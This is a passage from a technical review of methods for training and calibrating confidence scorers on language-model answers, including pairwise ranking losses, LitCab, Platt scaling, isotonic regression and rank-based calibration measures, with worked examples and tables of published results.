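Jin and colleagues appear to have chosen β using the same Mistral results they report, so those results may slightly overstate how well the method works. A β ten times larger worked almost as well, but one a hundred times larger was worse than no penalty on three of the four datasets.

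They also tested whether better ordering helps a system meet an accuracy target set by the user, in this case agreement with people on at least 85% of judgements. Using 500 labelled examples, the system lowers its confidence threshold step by step while an upper bound on the disagreement rate stays at or below 15%. This procedure is meant to meet the target at least 90% of the time. Items below the threshold go to a stronger judge, and the system gives no verdict if the last judge is also unsure. The next table shows how often the observed agreement reached 85% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

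| Judges, in order of use | Score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| | Plain ranking loss | 93.4% | 37.9% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| | Adaptive margin | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated annotators | 72.8% | 37.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
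| | Plain ranking loss | 75.7% | 33.4% | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| | Adaptive margin | 82.1% | 42.8% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

The adaptive version did best in every case but reached 90% in only two of the eight. Noise may explain part of the shortfall, because agreement measured on a finite test set can fall below 85% even when the true agreement is slightly above it. Noise is unlikely to explain the rates around 50% on HH-RLHF, where the plain loss again did worse than simulated annotators.

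### Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' method, Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking, is for models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes answer correctly without using the image, for example by guessing that a banana is yellow. The method's ranking term doesn't compare wrong answers with right ones.

For each question, the frozen model runs once with the real image and once with a solid black image of the same size. Each run yields a final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written an answer. The same small network turns the two states into two confidences, p_real and p_black. If the model answered correctly with the real image, the ranking term is

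max(0, γ − (p_real − p_black)).

Each pair therefore consists of two views of one question, and questions that the model got wrong don't enter the term at all. They affect training through the other two parts of the loss, which use only the real image:

loss = cross-entropy + β × Brier score + λ × ranking term.

An automatic search on held-out data chooses β, λ and γ. After training, the scorer needs only the real image.

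This term can still improve the ordering of wrong and right answers. The question is the same in both views, so the network can raise p_real above p_black only by using what the image contributes. Kapoor and colleagues found that the question alone predicts much of the grade, so an ordinary probe may learn little more than which questions are hard.

The test had 30,514 questions, most of them from datasets that played no part in training. The table shows averages over five models.

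| Training loss | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.786 | 0.071 | 0.184 |
| Without the Brier term | 0.780 | 0.085 | 0.190 |
| Without the ranking term | 0.753 | 0.081 | 0.196 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.199 |
| Cross-entropy alone, as a separate baseline | 0.766 | 0.093 | 0.194 |

The methods in the last two rows should be nearly the same. Most of the difference between them comes from one model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, where their AUROCs were 0.722 and 0.773. The full method therefore outperforms cross-entropy alone by between 0.02 and 0.034, depending on which version we compare it with.

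Removing the ranking term also made the scorer overconfident. Among answers with a stated confidence between 70% and 80%, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 64%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 3.1 to 10.7 percentage points. Among those between 60% and 70%, the gap widened from 1.6 to 8.3 points. Below 10% confidence, however, it narrowed from 16.9 to 14.0 points.

Removing the ranking term raised the average ECE by only about 0.01. In the main comparison, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but the fall in AUROC was. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the ranking term improved the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.801 but worsened the ECE from 0.049 to 0.089.

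The choice of a black image may matter a great deal. In a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, white, blurred, scrambled and random-noise images gave AUROCs of 0.678 to 0.722, all worse than using no ranking term. But something may have gone wrong in that test, because the area under the precision-recall curve for those images was only 0.51 to 0.54. Random scores should get about 0.67, since about two-thirds of this model's answers are right.

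The company's model has no image to remove. If its questions came with a document, the company could remove the document instead, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't test this.

### Probes trained on one answer at a time

Many probes are trained with cross-entropy, with extra weight on right or wrong answers, whichever are rarer. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes such a probe, a two-layer network that reads a reasoning model's hidden states. In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict the errors of models that match images with text. They found that predicting directly whether the model was right worked better than predicting the size of its loss.

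Giving wrong answers extra weight distorts the probabilities, just as discarding right answers at random does. Suppose the company weights the 30% of its answers that are wrong to count as much in total as the 70% that are right. The scorer's odds of error will then be 7/3 times too high. It will give a 37% chance of error to an answer whose true chance is 20%, and 50% to one with the average chance of 30%.

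*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) uses this effect. With balanced weights, a score of one half corresponds to an average attempt, and an added pairwise term trains the network to rank several attempts at the same question. The same weighting makes the calibration results of Khanmohammadi and colleagues harder to interpret, because they weight the cross-entropy term but not the Brier term. Part of the Brier term's benefit may come from undoing the distortion caused by the weighting.

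A probe can also be well calibrated and still order answers poorly. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes with the Brier score on 4,000 judgements. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe's ECE was 0.025 on new judgements about correctness, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On JudgeBench, a separate benchmark, that judge's probe had an ECE of 0.077 but an AUROC of only 0.581. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROCs on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. For five of the judges, the probe was the best of the 11 methods listed, though sometimes by very little.

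Radharapu and colleagues also compared the Brier score with cross-entropy on the same kind of probe. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, the ECE on correctness judgements was 0.037 with the Brier score and 0.150 with cross-entropy. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, cross-entropy did better, with 0.065 against 0.120. The comparison may be unfair to cross-entropy, because they got confidences by clipping the probe's raw output to between 0 and 1. A probe trained with cross-entropy normally outputs log-odds, and clipping those would make it look miscalibrated however well it had learned. They report no AUROCs for this comparison.

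### Changing only the loss

Testing whether a pairwise loss orders answers better than cross-entropy requires changing the loss while keeping the signals, network and training data the same. Few studies do this. Jin and colleagues don't train their network with cross-entropy, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't pair wrong answers with right ones. Srey and colleagues added a pairwise term to cross-entropy for single-input scorers, but the gains were unstable.

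*Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026), a close match from medicine, compares pairwise training with classification on the same patient assessments. Pairwise training reached a concordance (the share of comparable pairs in the right order) of 0.719 on one hospital dataset and 0.736 on the other, compared with 0.712 and 0.744 for classification. The confidence intervals for the differences all included zero. Retraining the network that reads the waveforms, instead of leaving it frozen, didn't consistently improve results either.

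Pulse waveforms are very different from a language model's answers, but the result matches the theory, which predicts that cross-entropy also learns the best ordering when data are plentiful. The company can easily train both versions on the same saved signals, but telling which is better is harder. With 30 wrong and 70 right test answers, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two AUROC estimates, a true AUROC advantage would have to be about 0.07 to have an 80% chance of being detected as statistically significant. None of the 20 gains from the adaptive margin was that large. Unless the difference is large, the company should use unweighted cross-entropy, because its outputs are already estimates of probabilities.

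## Ranking several answers to the same question

Scorers such as Jin and colleagues' network learn from pairs drawn from different questions. The alternative is to sample several answers to one question, grade them, and train the scorer to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. Papers on this approach score confidence rather than uncertainty, so in this section a higher score means the answer is more likely to be right.

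The two answers in such a pair share everything that depends only on the question, including its difficulty and topic. If a confidence score is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the answer, the question part cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The scorer can therefore lower its loss only by using differences between the answers, not by learning that questions about minor football clubs are hard.

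The drawback is that the scorer never learns to compare answers to different questions. Suppose the right and wrong answers get confidences of 0.3 and 0.1 on a hard question, and 0.9 and 0.6 on an easy one. The right answer scores higher on each question. But the two questions together make four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and in one of them the right answer (0.3) scores below the wrong one (0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Keeping only answers with a confidence above 0.5 would keep the wrong answer to the easy question and reject the right answer to the hard one.

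Raising both confidences on the hard question by 0.4 would put all four pairs in order. But it wouldn't change the gap in confidence between answers to the same question, so a loss on those gaps doesn't train the scorer to make this change.

This also makes the scores harder to turn into probabilities. The logistic loss leaves a constant in the scores undetermined. When pairs compare answers to different questions, that constant is the same for all answers, so held-out graded answers can recover it. When each pair compares two answers to the same question, each question can have its own constant, and graded answers to old questions don't determine the constant for a new one.

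### Measuring the two kinds of ordering

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the AUROC into two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the example, λ is ½, the within-question AUROC is 1 and the between-question AUROC is ½, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. λ shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. If 100 questions each have two right and two wrong answers, λ is 1%, so the pooled AUROC barely reflects the ordering within questions.

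The opposite failure is also possible. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine two questions with ten answers each. On one, nine answers are right and all ten have a score of 1. On the other, one answer is right and all ten have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5.

Raw token probabilities tend to follow this second pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty on five models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the datasets, all 20 combinations of model and measure ordered questions by difficulty better than they ordered answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ordering of answers to the same question was close to chance on all four measures. The comparison somewhat favours the ordering of questions, because each question's score is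 averaged over many answers and is therefore less noisy.

A trained predictor can also fail to rank solutions to the same problem. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a solution's first four tokens to predict whether it will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to different problems were pooled, but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, where chance is 0.5. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the solution reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

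Signals taken after the answer is finished can do better. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions of equal measured difficulty, and the models' stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. Questions of equal difficulty can differ in topic, so this is a weaker control than comparing answers to the same question.

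Agents work through a task in many steps, and the step number alone might predict failure, so comparing confidences within the same task may not be enough of a control. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore includes a measure that compares only confidences from the same step of the same task.

### A margin between the true answer and its rivals

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, used multiple-choice questions, which come with a list of wrong answers. Let s be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Their loss for one question is

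Σ max(0, τ + s(wrong) − s(right)),

summed over the wrong answers. This is the hinge loss with margin τ, applied to log probabilities.

They fine-tuned all the weights of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. On multiple-choice datasets that they hadn't used for training, the ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.057 and accuracy stayed at 76.9%. On a harder set of exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.144. (They computed the ECE over all the listed answers, so these figures aren't comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only.)

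They also tried the negative logarithm of the right answer's share of the total probability as a loss. With only one other answer, this is the logistic pairwise loss. It lowered the ECE to 0.065. The margin loss lowered it slightly more and also did better on the three other models they tested.

Within-question training probably improved calibration because Jiang and colleagues define confidence as the answer's probability divided by the total for all the listed answers. Adding a constant to every log probability on a question doesn't change that ratio, so it depends only on the differences between log probabilities, which the loss trains.

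This works less well without a ready-made list of possible answers. When the answer was a phrase from a passage, the candidates were the five most promising phrases the search found, and the ECE fell only from 0.114 to 0.112. The company's customers ask open questions, which have no complete list of possible answers.

Fine-tuning can also change which answer the model gives. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, a T5 model gave nearly all the probability to respiration before fine-tuning and 0.83 to photosynthesis afterwards. The new answer is correct, but grades collected on the old answers no longer describe the model.

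### LitCab

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, kept the model frozen and trained a single linear layer. At each position t in an answer, a language model turns its last hidden state h(t) into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. LitCab adds a correction to those scores:

new scores(t) = old scores(t) + W h(t) + b,

where W and b are the trained parameters. The new scores give new token probabilities in the usual way. For an answer of L tokens, the confidence is the L-th root of the product of their probabilities.

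W has one weight for each pair of a vocabulary token and a hidden-state dimension. For Llama2-7B, that is 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million weights. This is just under 2% of the model, but 32,000 times as many weights as a linear probe on the same hidden state.

For tasks with short answers, Liu and colleagues used the dataset's reference answer as the right answer to each training question and collected three wrong answers by sampling from the model. Most tasks had 2,000 training questions, but TruthfulQA had 397. For tasks with paragraph-length answers, they split the model's text into claims, so both the right and wrong examples came from the model. On the short-answer tasks, the layer could partly learn how reference answers are worded, a risk that also applies to ready-made datasets.

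The loss for each question is

Σ max(0, 1 + p(wrong) − p(right)),

where p is the confidence and the sum runs over the three wrong answers. Because p lies between 0 and 1, this is a case of the oversized margin described earlier, and the loss is just

3 + Σ p(wrong) − 3 p(right).

If we paired each wrong answer with the right answer to some other question, LitCab's total loss over the training set would be the same. LitCab controls for question difficulty by balancing the weights of right and wrong answers within each question, rather than by comparing the answers. The right answer counts three times and the three wrong ones count once each, so raising all four confidences equally does not reduce the loss.

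Such a margin also pushes confidences towards 0 and 1. In practice, starting the layer with all its weights at zero, training it slowly and stopping early probably limit this effect.

Liu and colleagues tested LitCab on eight tasks, ranging from trivia to biographies. With Llama2-7B, the average ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.093. More than half of that drop came from QAMPARI, a task whose questions have several right answers, where the ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.096. On WikiQA it didn't change. The ordering of answers across questions hardly improved. Among the most confident half of the answers, average accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.1%.

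### How LitCab compares with later methods

*Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024) replaces LitCab's large layer with a linear probe called ActCab. The probe takes the average of an answer's last-layer hidden states as input and scores each answer separately. It is trained on four of the model's own answers per question. On LitCab's five short-answer tasks, the average ECE was 0.054 for ActCab and 0.089 for LitCab. With right-or-wrong labels, the probe's ECE was 0.080, so most of the advantage came from replacing those labels with the observed accuracy of answers with similar predicted confidence. A far smaller scorer trained without pairs was therefore at least as well calibrated as LitCab, though the paper's comparison doesn't include AUROC.

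LitCab did much worse on some newer models. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, CCPS, in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. CCPS nudges the hidden states to make the answer's tokens less likely, and trains a small network on how the model's outputs change. The table gives averages over three versions of the MMLU exam, none of which was used for training.

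| Model | LitCab ECE | CCPS ECE | LitCab AUROC | CCPS AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.432 | 0.057 | 0.653 | 0.741 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.190 | 0.057 | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.400 | 0.065 | 0.666 | 0.757 |

Some of the Qwen figures can't be right. On the multiple-choice version of MMLU, the paper lists LitCab's ECE for Qwen2.5-14B as 0.456 and the Brier score as 0.200. The Brier score must be at least the square of the ECE, which is 0.208, because the average of squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B on the same test have the same problem. The open-ended results don't have this problem, and LitCab's ECE on the two Qwen models was still 0.344 and 0.284 there.

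The comparison may also understate how well LitCab works. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, including a learning rate ten times the one in the LitCab paper. LitCab's loss keeps pushing confidences towards 0 and 1, so the higher rate could easily make its calibration worse.

### Letting the correction change the answer

In the published experiments, LitCab only scores answers that the original model has written. But its correction applies to the same token scores that the model uses to generate text, so using it during generation could change the answers.

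Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia, and its logits are 2.0 for Sydney and 1.5 for Canberra, with negligible probability on all other answers. It gives Sydney a probability of 62% and answers Sydney. If LitCab adds 1 to Canberra's logit, Sydney's probability drops to 38%. When LitCab is used as a scorer, the answer remains Sydney, but with this lower confidence. If the model generated its answer from the corrected logits, it would answer Canberra.

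Ranking several answers to the same question could raise accuracy, but it would change the answers the system gives, so the company would need to grade the new ones. A correction trained to separate a few sampled answers might also make the writing worse in ways that a confidence test wouldn't detect.

The ActCab paper's method, CoDec, uses confidence to help choose the answer. At each step, it takes the seven most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest weighted average of probability and ActCab confidence. It then chooses between two answers to the same question, keeping the new one only if ActCab gives it more confidence than the model's ordinary answer.

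### Which pairs suit which decision

Pairs of answers to the same question are suitable training data for choosing among candidate answers. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled several solutions to each question and took a vote weighted by confidence. Each solution's weight is proportional to e^(c/T), where c is its confidence and T is a temperature. Adding the same constant to every confidence on a question doesn't change the vote, so it doesn't matter that training on these pairs can't determine that constant.

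They compared four kinds of confidence across nine models and four benchmarks. The last column shows how many fewer samples a weighted vote over ten solutions uses than a majority vote needs to reach the same accuracy.

| Confidence | ECE after rescaling | Within-question pairs in order | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
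| Answer probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. The four methods ranked the same by savings as by how well they ordered answers to the same question, but with so few methods, the rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

A vote weighted by scores can pick the wrong answer even when the scores rank every correct solution above every wrong one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five solutions give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct solution scores 2. The wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2, but picking the highest-scoring solution would have given the right answer.

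Training on pairs of answers to different questions suits the task of deciding whether to trust a single answer. The company gives each customer one answer and wants to find the day's 50 riskiest answers, so it always compares answers to different questions. A question's difficulty and topic are useful evidence of that risk, but training on pairs from the same question is designed to ignore them.

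Within-question pairs would also use the company's grading budget poorly. Suppose it graded four answers to each of 75 questions instead of one answer to each of 300. If the model got 45 questions right every time, 15 wrong every time, and the other 15 right twice and wrong twice, only those last 15 would provide within-question pairs, for a total of 60. Pairing each of the 90 wrong answers with each of the 210 right ones, regardless of question, would give 18,900 pairs, though from only 75 questions.

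If the company later has the model draft several replies to each customer, it could use a scorer trained to compare answers to the same question to pick the best draft, and one trained to compare answers to different questions to decide whether staff should check it. The company should train the second scorer on graded examples of the drafts picked using the first, because their error rate will differ from that of ordinary answers.

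## Turning the ranked scores into probabilities and testing them

The company now has a trained scorer and 50 held-out graded answers, 15 of them wrong, which it can use to turn the scores into probabilities. A score of 2 doesn't correspond to any particular risk of error, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the pairwise loss, and the size of the gaps between scores depends on the training settings.

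The company can't use the training answers for this step, because a scorer usually ranks them more accurately than it ranks new answers. If the scorer puts every training pair in the correct order, the best-fitting curve jumps straight from 0% to 100%.

### Finding the missing constant

Suppose the gaps between scores are right and only the constant is missing. A score z then becomes a probability of error through

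p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z + b))),

where b is the shift. The right b makes the average probability equal the known error rate.

Take five answers with scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from a stream in which 30% of answers are wrong. With b at 0 the average probability is 50%, and with b at −1 it is 33%. Trying values in between −1 and −1.5 leads to −1.21, where the average is 30%. (The log-odds of 30%, −0.85, looks like an obvious shortcut, but it gives an average of 36% because the curve isn't a straight line.)

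| Score | No shift | Shift of −1.21 | Scores doubled, shift of −2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% | 49% |
| 0 | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| −1 | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| −2 | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 30% |

If the company rejects answers with more than a 20% chance of error, it keeps the last two answers with the right shift but only the last one without a shift.

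Fifty graded answers give only a rough estimate of the shift. If their scores are spread like these five, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.36, so the 95% interval for the middle answer's probability runs from 13% to 38%.

The last column shows what would happen if longer training doubled every score. The order and the average stay the same, but the middle answer now falls below the 20% limit. A shift can't correct this, because the scale of the scores is wrong too.

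### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a slope a as well as a shift:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

The slope and shift are the values that minimise cross-entropy on the held-out answers. For the doubled scores, a slope of 0.5 and a shift of −1.21 recover the probabilities in the third column. A positive slope leaves the AUROC unchanged, and a negative slope usually indicates a problem with the scorer.

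Platt scaling suits small samples because it has only two parameters, but the company's sample is very small. If the true slope is 1, an estimate of it from 50 answers like the five above could easily fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6.

Platt scaling works best on log-odds, which a model trained with the logistic pairwise loss is meant to learn. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) studies models trained after discarding many examples of the more common class. It proves that Platt scaling can't fully correct even a perfect model when applied to the model's probabilities. Applying it to the log-odds can fully correct such a model, because discarding examples at random only adds a constant to the log-odds.

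More data doesn't help if the true curve has a different shape from Platt's. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. This could happen to the company if even its safest answers were wrong 10% of the time, because the error rate Platt scaling predicts keeps falling towards zero.

### Isotonic regression

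Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape for the curve except that it never decreases. It finds the step curve of this kind with the smallest squared error on the held-out answers. It sorts the answers by score, marks wrong ones 1 and right ones 0, and averages neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group has the higher error rate.

The six answers from the earlier example, sorted by score, are right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The right answer in fifth place is out of order, so the method pools it with the two wrong answers before it. The six probabilities of being wrong are then 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1.

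This never reverses a pair, but it creates ties. In the example, the two misordered pairs become ties and the AUROC rises from 0.778 to 0.889, but only on the answers used to fit the curve. On new answers, a tie can just as easily replace a correct ordering. If the company only needs a ranking, it can use the original scores to break ties.

The probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends are a worse problem. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) point out that if the highest-scoring held-out answer is wrong, that one answer is enough to give every new answer with a higher score a 100% chance of error.

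The usual advice has long been to use Platt scaling on small samples. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared it with isotonic regression on eight problems with between 32 and 8,192 held-out cases, and Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000. However, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) got better results from isotonic regression with only tens of labels when estimating how well image classifiers find rare categories. Still, with 50 answers, the company should start with Platt scaling.

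### Does ranking first give better probabilities?

Menon and colleagues make a theoretical case for training with a ranking loss and then applying isotonic regression. The best possible ranking is an increasing function of the true risk, so all answers with the same score have the same true risk. With enough data, the error rate at each score is therefore the true probability of error.

Their experiments suggest that the conversion from scores to probabilities matters more than the ranking loss. On a news-classification task, logistic regression had a squared error of 0.0579, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.0423. Replacing logistic regression with a ranking loss lowered it only slightly more, to 0.0419. On hospital records, isotonic regression made logistic regression slightly worse, and the ranking loss improved the AUROC only from 0.7066 to 0.7081.

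A conversion can also use information about the group an answer belongs to. *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores of a shopping site's ranking model into click probabilities. It uses a small network that takes the score and the context, such as the user's country or device, with a penalty that discourages the output from falling as the score rises. Products in the same search share a context, so they keep their order, but products in different searches can change places. The method reduced calibration error within groups by more than 10% compared with other conversions.

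They had millions of searches to learn from. The company could fit one slope for all its answers and separate shifts for billing and delivery questions, but even then it would have only about 25 held-out answers for each shift.

### Training for both goals at once

Adding cross-entropy to the ranking loss removes the need for a separate step to convert scores into probabilities, because cross-entropy determines the constant that the ranking loss leaves open. However, the two losses can conflict when data is limited, and combining them gave unstable gains in Truth Anchoring.

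Research on advertising and search has also found tension between ranking and calibration. In *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), a loss computed on one item at a time gave the best calibration of any single loss, but it ranked items less well. The paper's own method, which separates this loss from the ranking loss with an extra calibration module, did best on both. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022) argues that adding the two losses together makes it unclear what a model's single output means. Its model instead produces one number for a click and another for no click. Cross-entropy trains the difference between them, which sets the probability, while the ranking loss compares each number across items.

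### SegWithU keeps two outputs

*SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives a frozen model separate outputs for probabilities and ranking. The frozen model labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan, for example as heart muscle or background. A small added network with about 100,000 parameters takes the frozen model's internal features, nudges them in eight fixed patterns, and measures how much the predicted probabilities change.

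The calibration output U is always positive. It divides the frozen model's logits by √(1 + U), which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the chosen label. Cross-entropy on the resulting probabilities trains this output. The ranking output is an unrestricted number, and three losses train it:

- a logistic pairwise loss with a margin and a temperature, on pairs of one wrong and one right voxel
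- cross-entropy for predicting whether each voxel is wrong
- a penalty on wrong voxels with low uncertainty.

SegWithU had the highest AUROC of nine methods on all three datasets: 0.984 on heart scans, 0.995 on brain scans and 0.993 on liver scans, though the liver test had only ten scans. Its Brier score was never the best and barely improved on that of temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fixed number. On heart scans, SegWithU scored 0.0113 and temperature scaling scored 0.0115.

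The next table shows what each output contributes on the heart scans.

| Version | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration output only | 0.708 | 0.0114 |
| Ranking output only | 0.982 | 0.0122 |
| Both outputs | 0.984 | 0.0113 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.971 | 0.0115 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking need separate outputs. But the calibration-only version is a weak baseline, since temperature scaling with an ordinary entropy score ranks errors far better. They also don't test the simplest alternative, which is to train the ranking output alone and convert its scores to probabilities with Platt scaling.

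Removing the pairwise loss lowered the AUROC to 0.928, while removing the cross-entropy on errors lowered it only to 0.975. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding a pairwise loss to cross-entropy can help on a frozen model. However, Fu and colleagues chose the settings for all the losses together, and each heart scan supplies about a million labelled voxels.

With separate outputs for ranking and probability, a model can also rank one answer as riskier than another but give it a lower probability of error. For the company, a single ranking score with Platt scaling is simpler and needs fewer labels.

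### A test protocol

The company should finalize the scorer, the conversion and the refusal rate before it looks at the 100 test answers, 30 of which are wrong. It can then proceed as follows.

1. Score the test answers with the new scorer and three baselines: the raw score, the raw score after Platt scaling, and a cross-entropy scorer that uses the same signals. The raw score shows whether training helped the ordering. Platt scaling on the raw score shows whether the extra signals improved the probabilities. The cross-entropy scorer shows whether the ranking loss itself made a difference, so it should get the same conversion.
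2. Compute each AUROC and bootstrap the differences by question, with identical resamples for both scores, as Agnimo and colleagues do, so that an unusually easy sample affects both.
3. Compute the Brier score and ECE for every output that claims to be a probability. A useful scorer must beat the constant forecast's Brier score of 0.21.
4. Measure accuracy at the refusal rate the company will use. If it handles 250 answers a day and can recheck 50, that rate is 20%.

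Refusing 20% of the 100 test answers leaves 80. Refusing at random would leave 70% of those right on average, and a perfect ranking would leave 87.5% right. If 15 of the 20 refused answers are wrong, accuracy on the rest is 81%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Two rank-based measures of calibration

ECE is unreliable on a test set this small. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate a squared version of it for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten bins and 100 answers, it averages 0.017, equivalent to a typical gap of 13 percentage points due entirely to chance. Using more bins increases this gap, while using fewer can hide real errors.

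Their alternative, rankECE, needs no bins. They sort the answers by stated probability p and compute the residual y − p for each, where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They then multiply each residual by the next one in the list, add up the products and divide by the number of answers.

If the probabilities are right, the positive and negative products of neighbouring residuals balance out, so they average zero. If the probabilities are too high or too low in some range, neighbouring residuals there tend to have the same sign, so their products tend to be positive. Suppose ten answers have stated risks close to 50% and all are right. Each residual is about −0.5 and each of the nine products is about 0.25, so rankECE is about 0.225. Its square root, 0.47, is close to the true gap of 0.5.

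On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four sentiment classifiers with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. Overall, it came closer to the true value than the binned versions did. Ten fixed bins worked well for two classifiers but not for the other two.

They also provide a significance test for perfect calibration. With 100 answers and risks like those in the five-answer example, rankECE must exceed about 0.028 to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points, so passing the test doesn't show that the company's probabilities are accurate.

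Rank-calibration is a different idea that applies to scores that aren't probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a score rank-calibrated if answers with lower uncertainty are always better on average. To measure departures from this, they divide the answers into equal groups by uncertainty. For each group, they calculate the share of other groups with equal or lower uncertainty and the share with equal or higher accuracy. They then average the differences between these two shares across all groups.

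Suppose four groups, ordered from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 90%, 60%, 80% and 50%. If they were ordered from most to least accurate, the first and last groups would stay in place and the middle two would swap. Each middle group is one place off, out of a possible three, so the rank-calibration error is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or about 0.17.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a strictly monotone curve can turn a score into true probabilities only if the score is rank-calibrated, so it is useful to check this before conversion. Platt scaling can't fix a score that fails the check, because it keeps the groups in the same order. The paper says the same of isotonic regression, but pooling can help. It would give both middle groups an accuracy of 70%, which removes the error. But when groups are small, neighbouring ones often end up in the wrong order by chance. If the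 company made five groups of 20 test answers, each group's accuracy would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Failures among the most confident answers

AUROC gives every pair equal weight, so it can be high even if the answers with the lowest uncertainty are no more accurate than average. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If 270 of the wrong answers have higher uncertainty than every right one and the other 30 have lower uncertainty than every right one, the AUROC is 0.9. The 100 answers with the lowest uncertainty include all 30 of the latter, so their error rate is 30%, the same as for all the answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about systems with strict safety limits, and recommends also measuring whether a system keeps to its stated risk.

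Language models' raw scores can fail in this way after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after this stage on about 22,000 trivia questions. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6%. The percentages in the table come from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

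| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers wrong, before | Share wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
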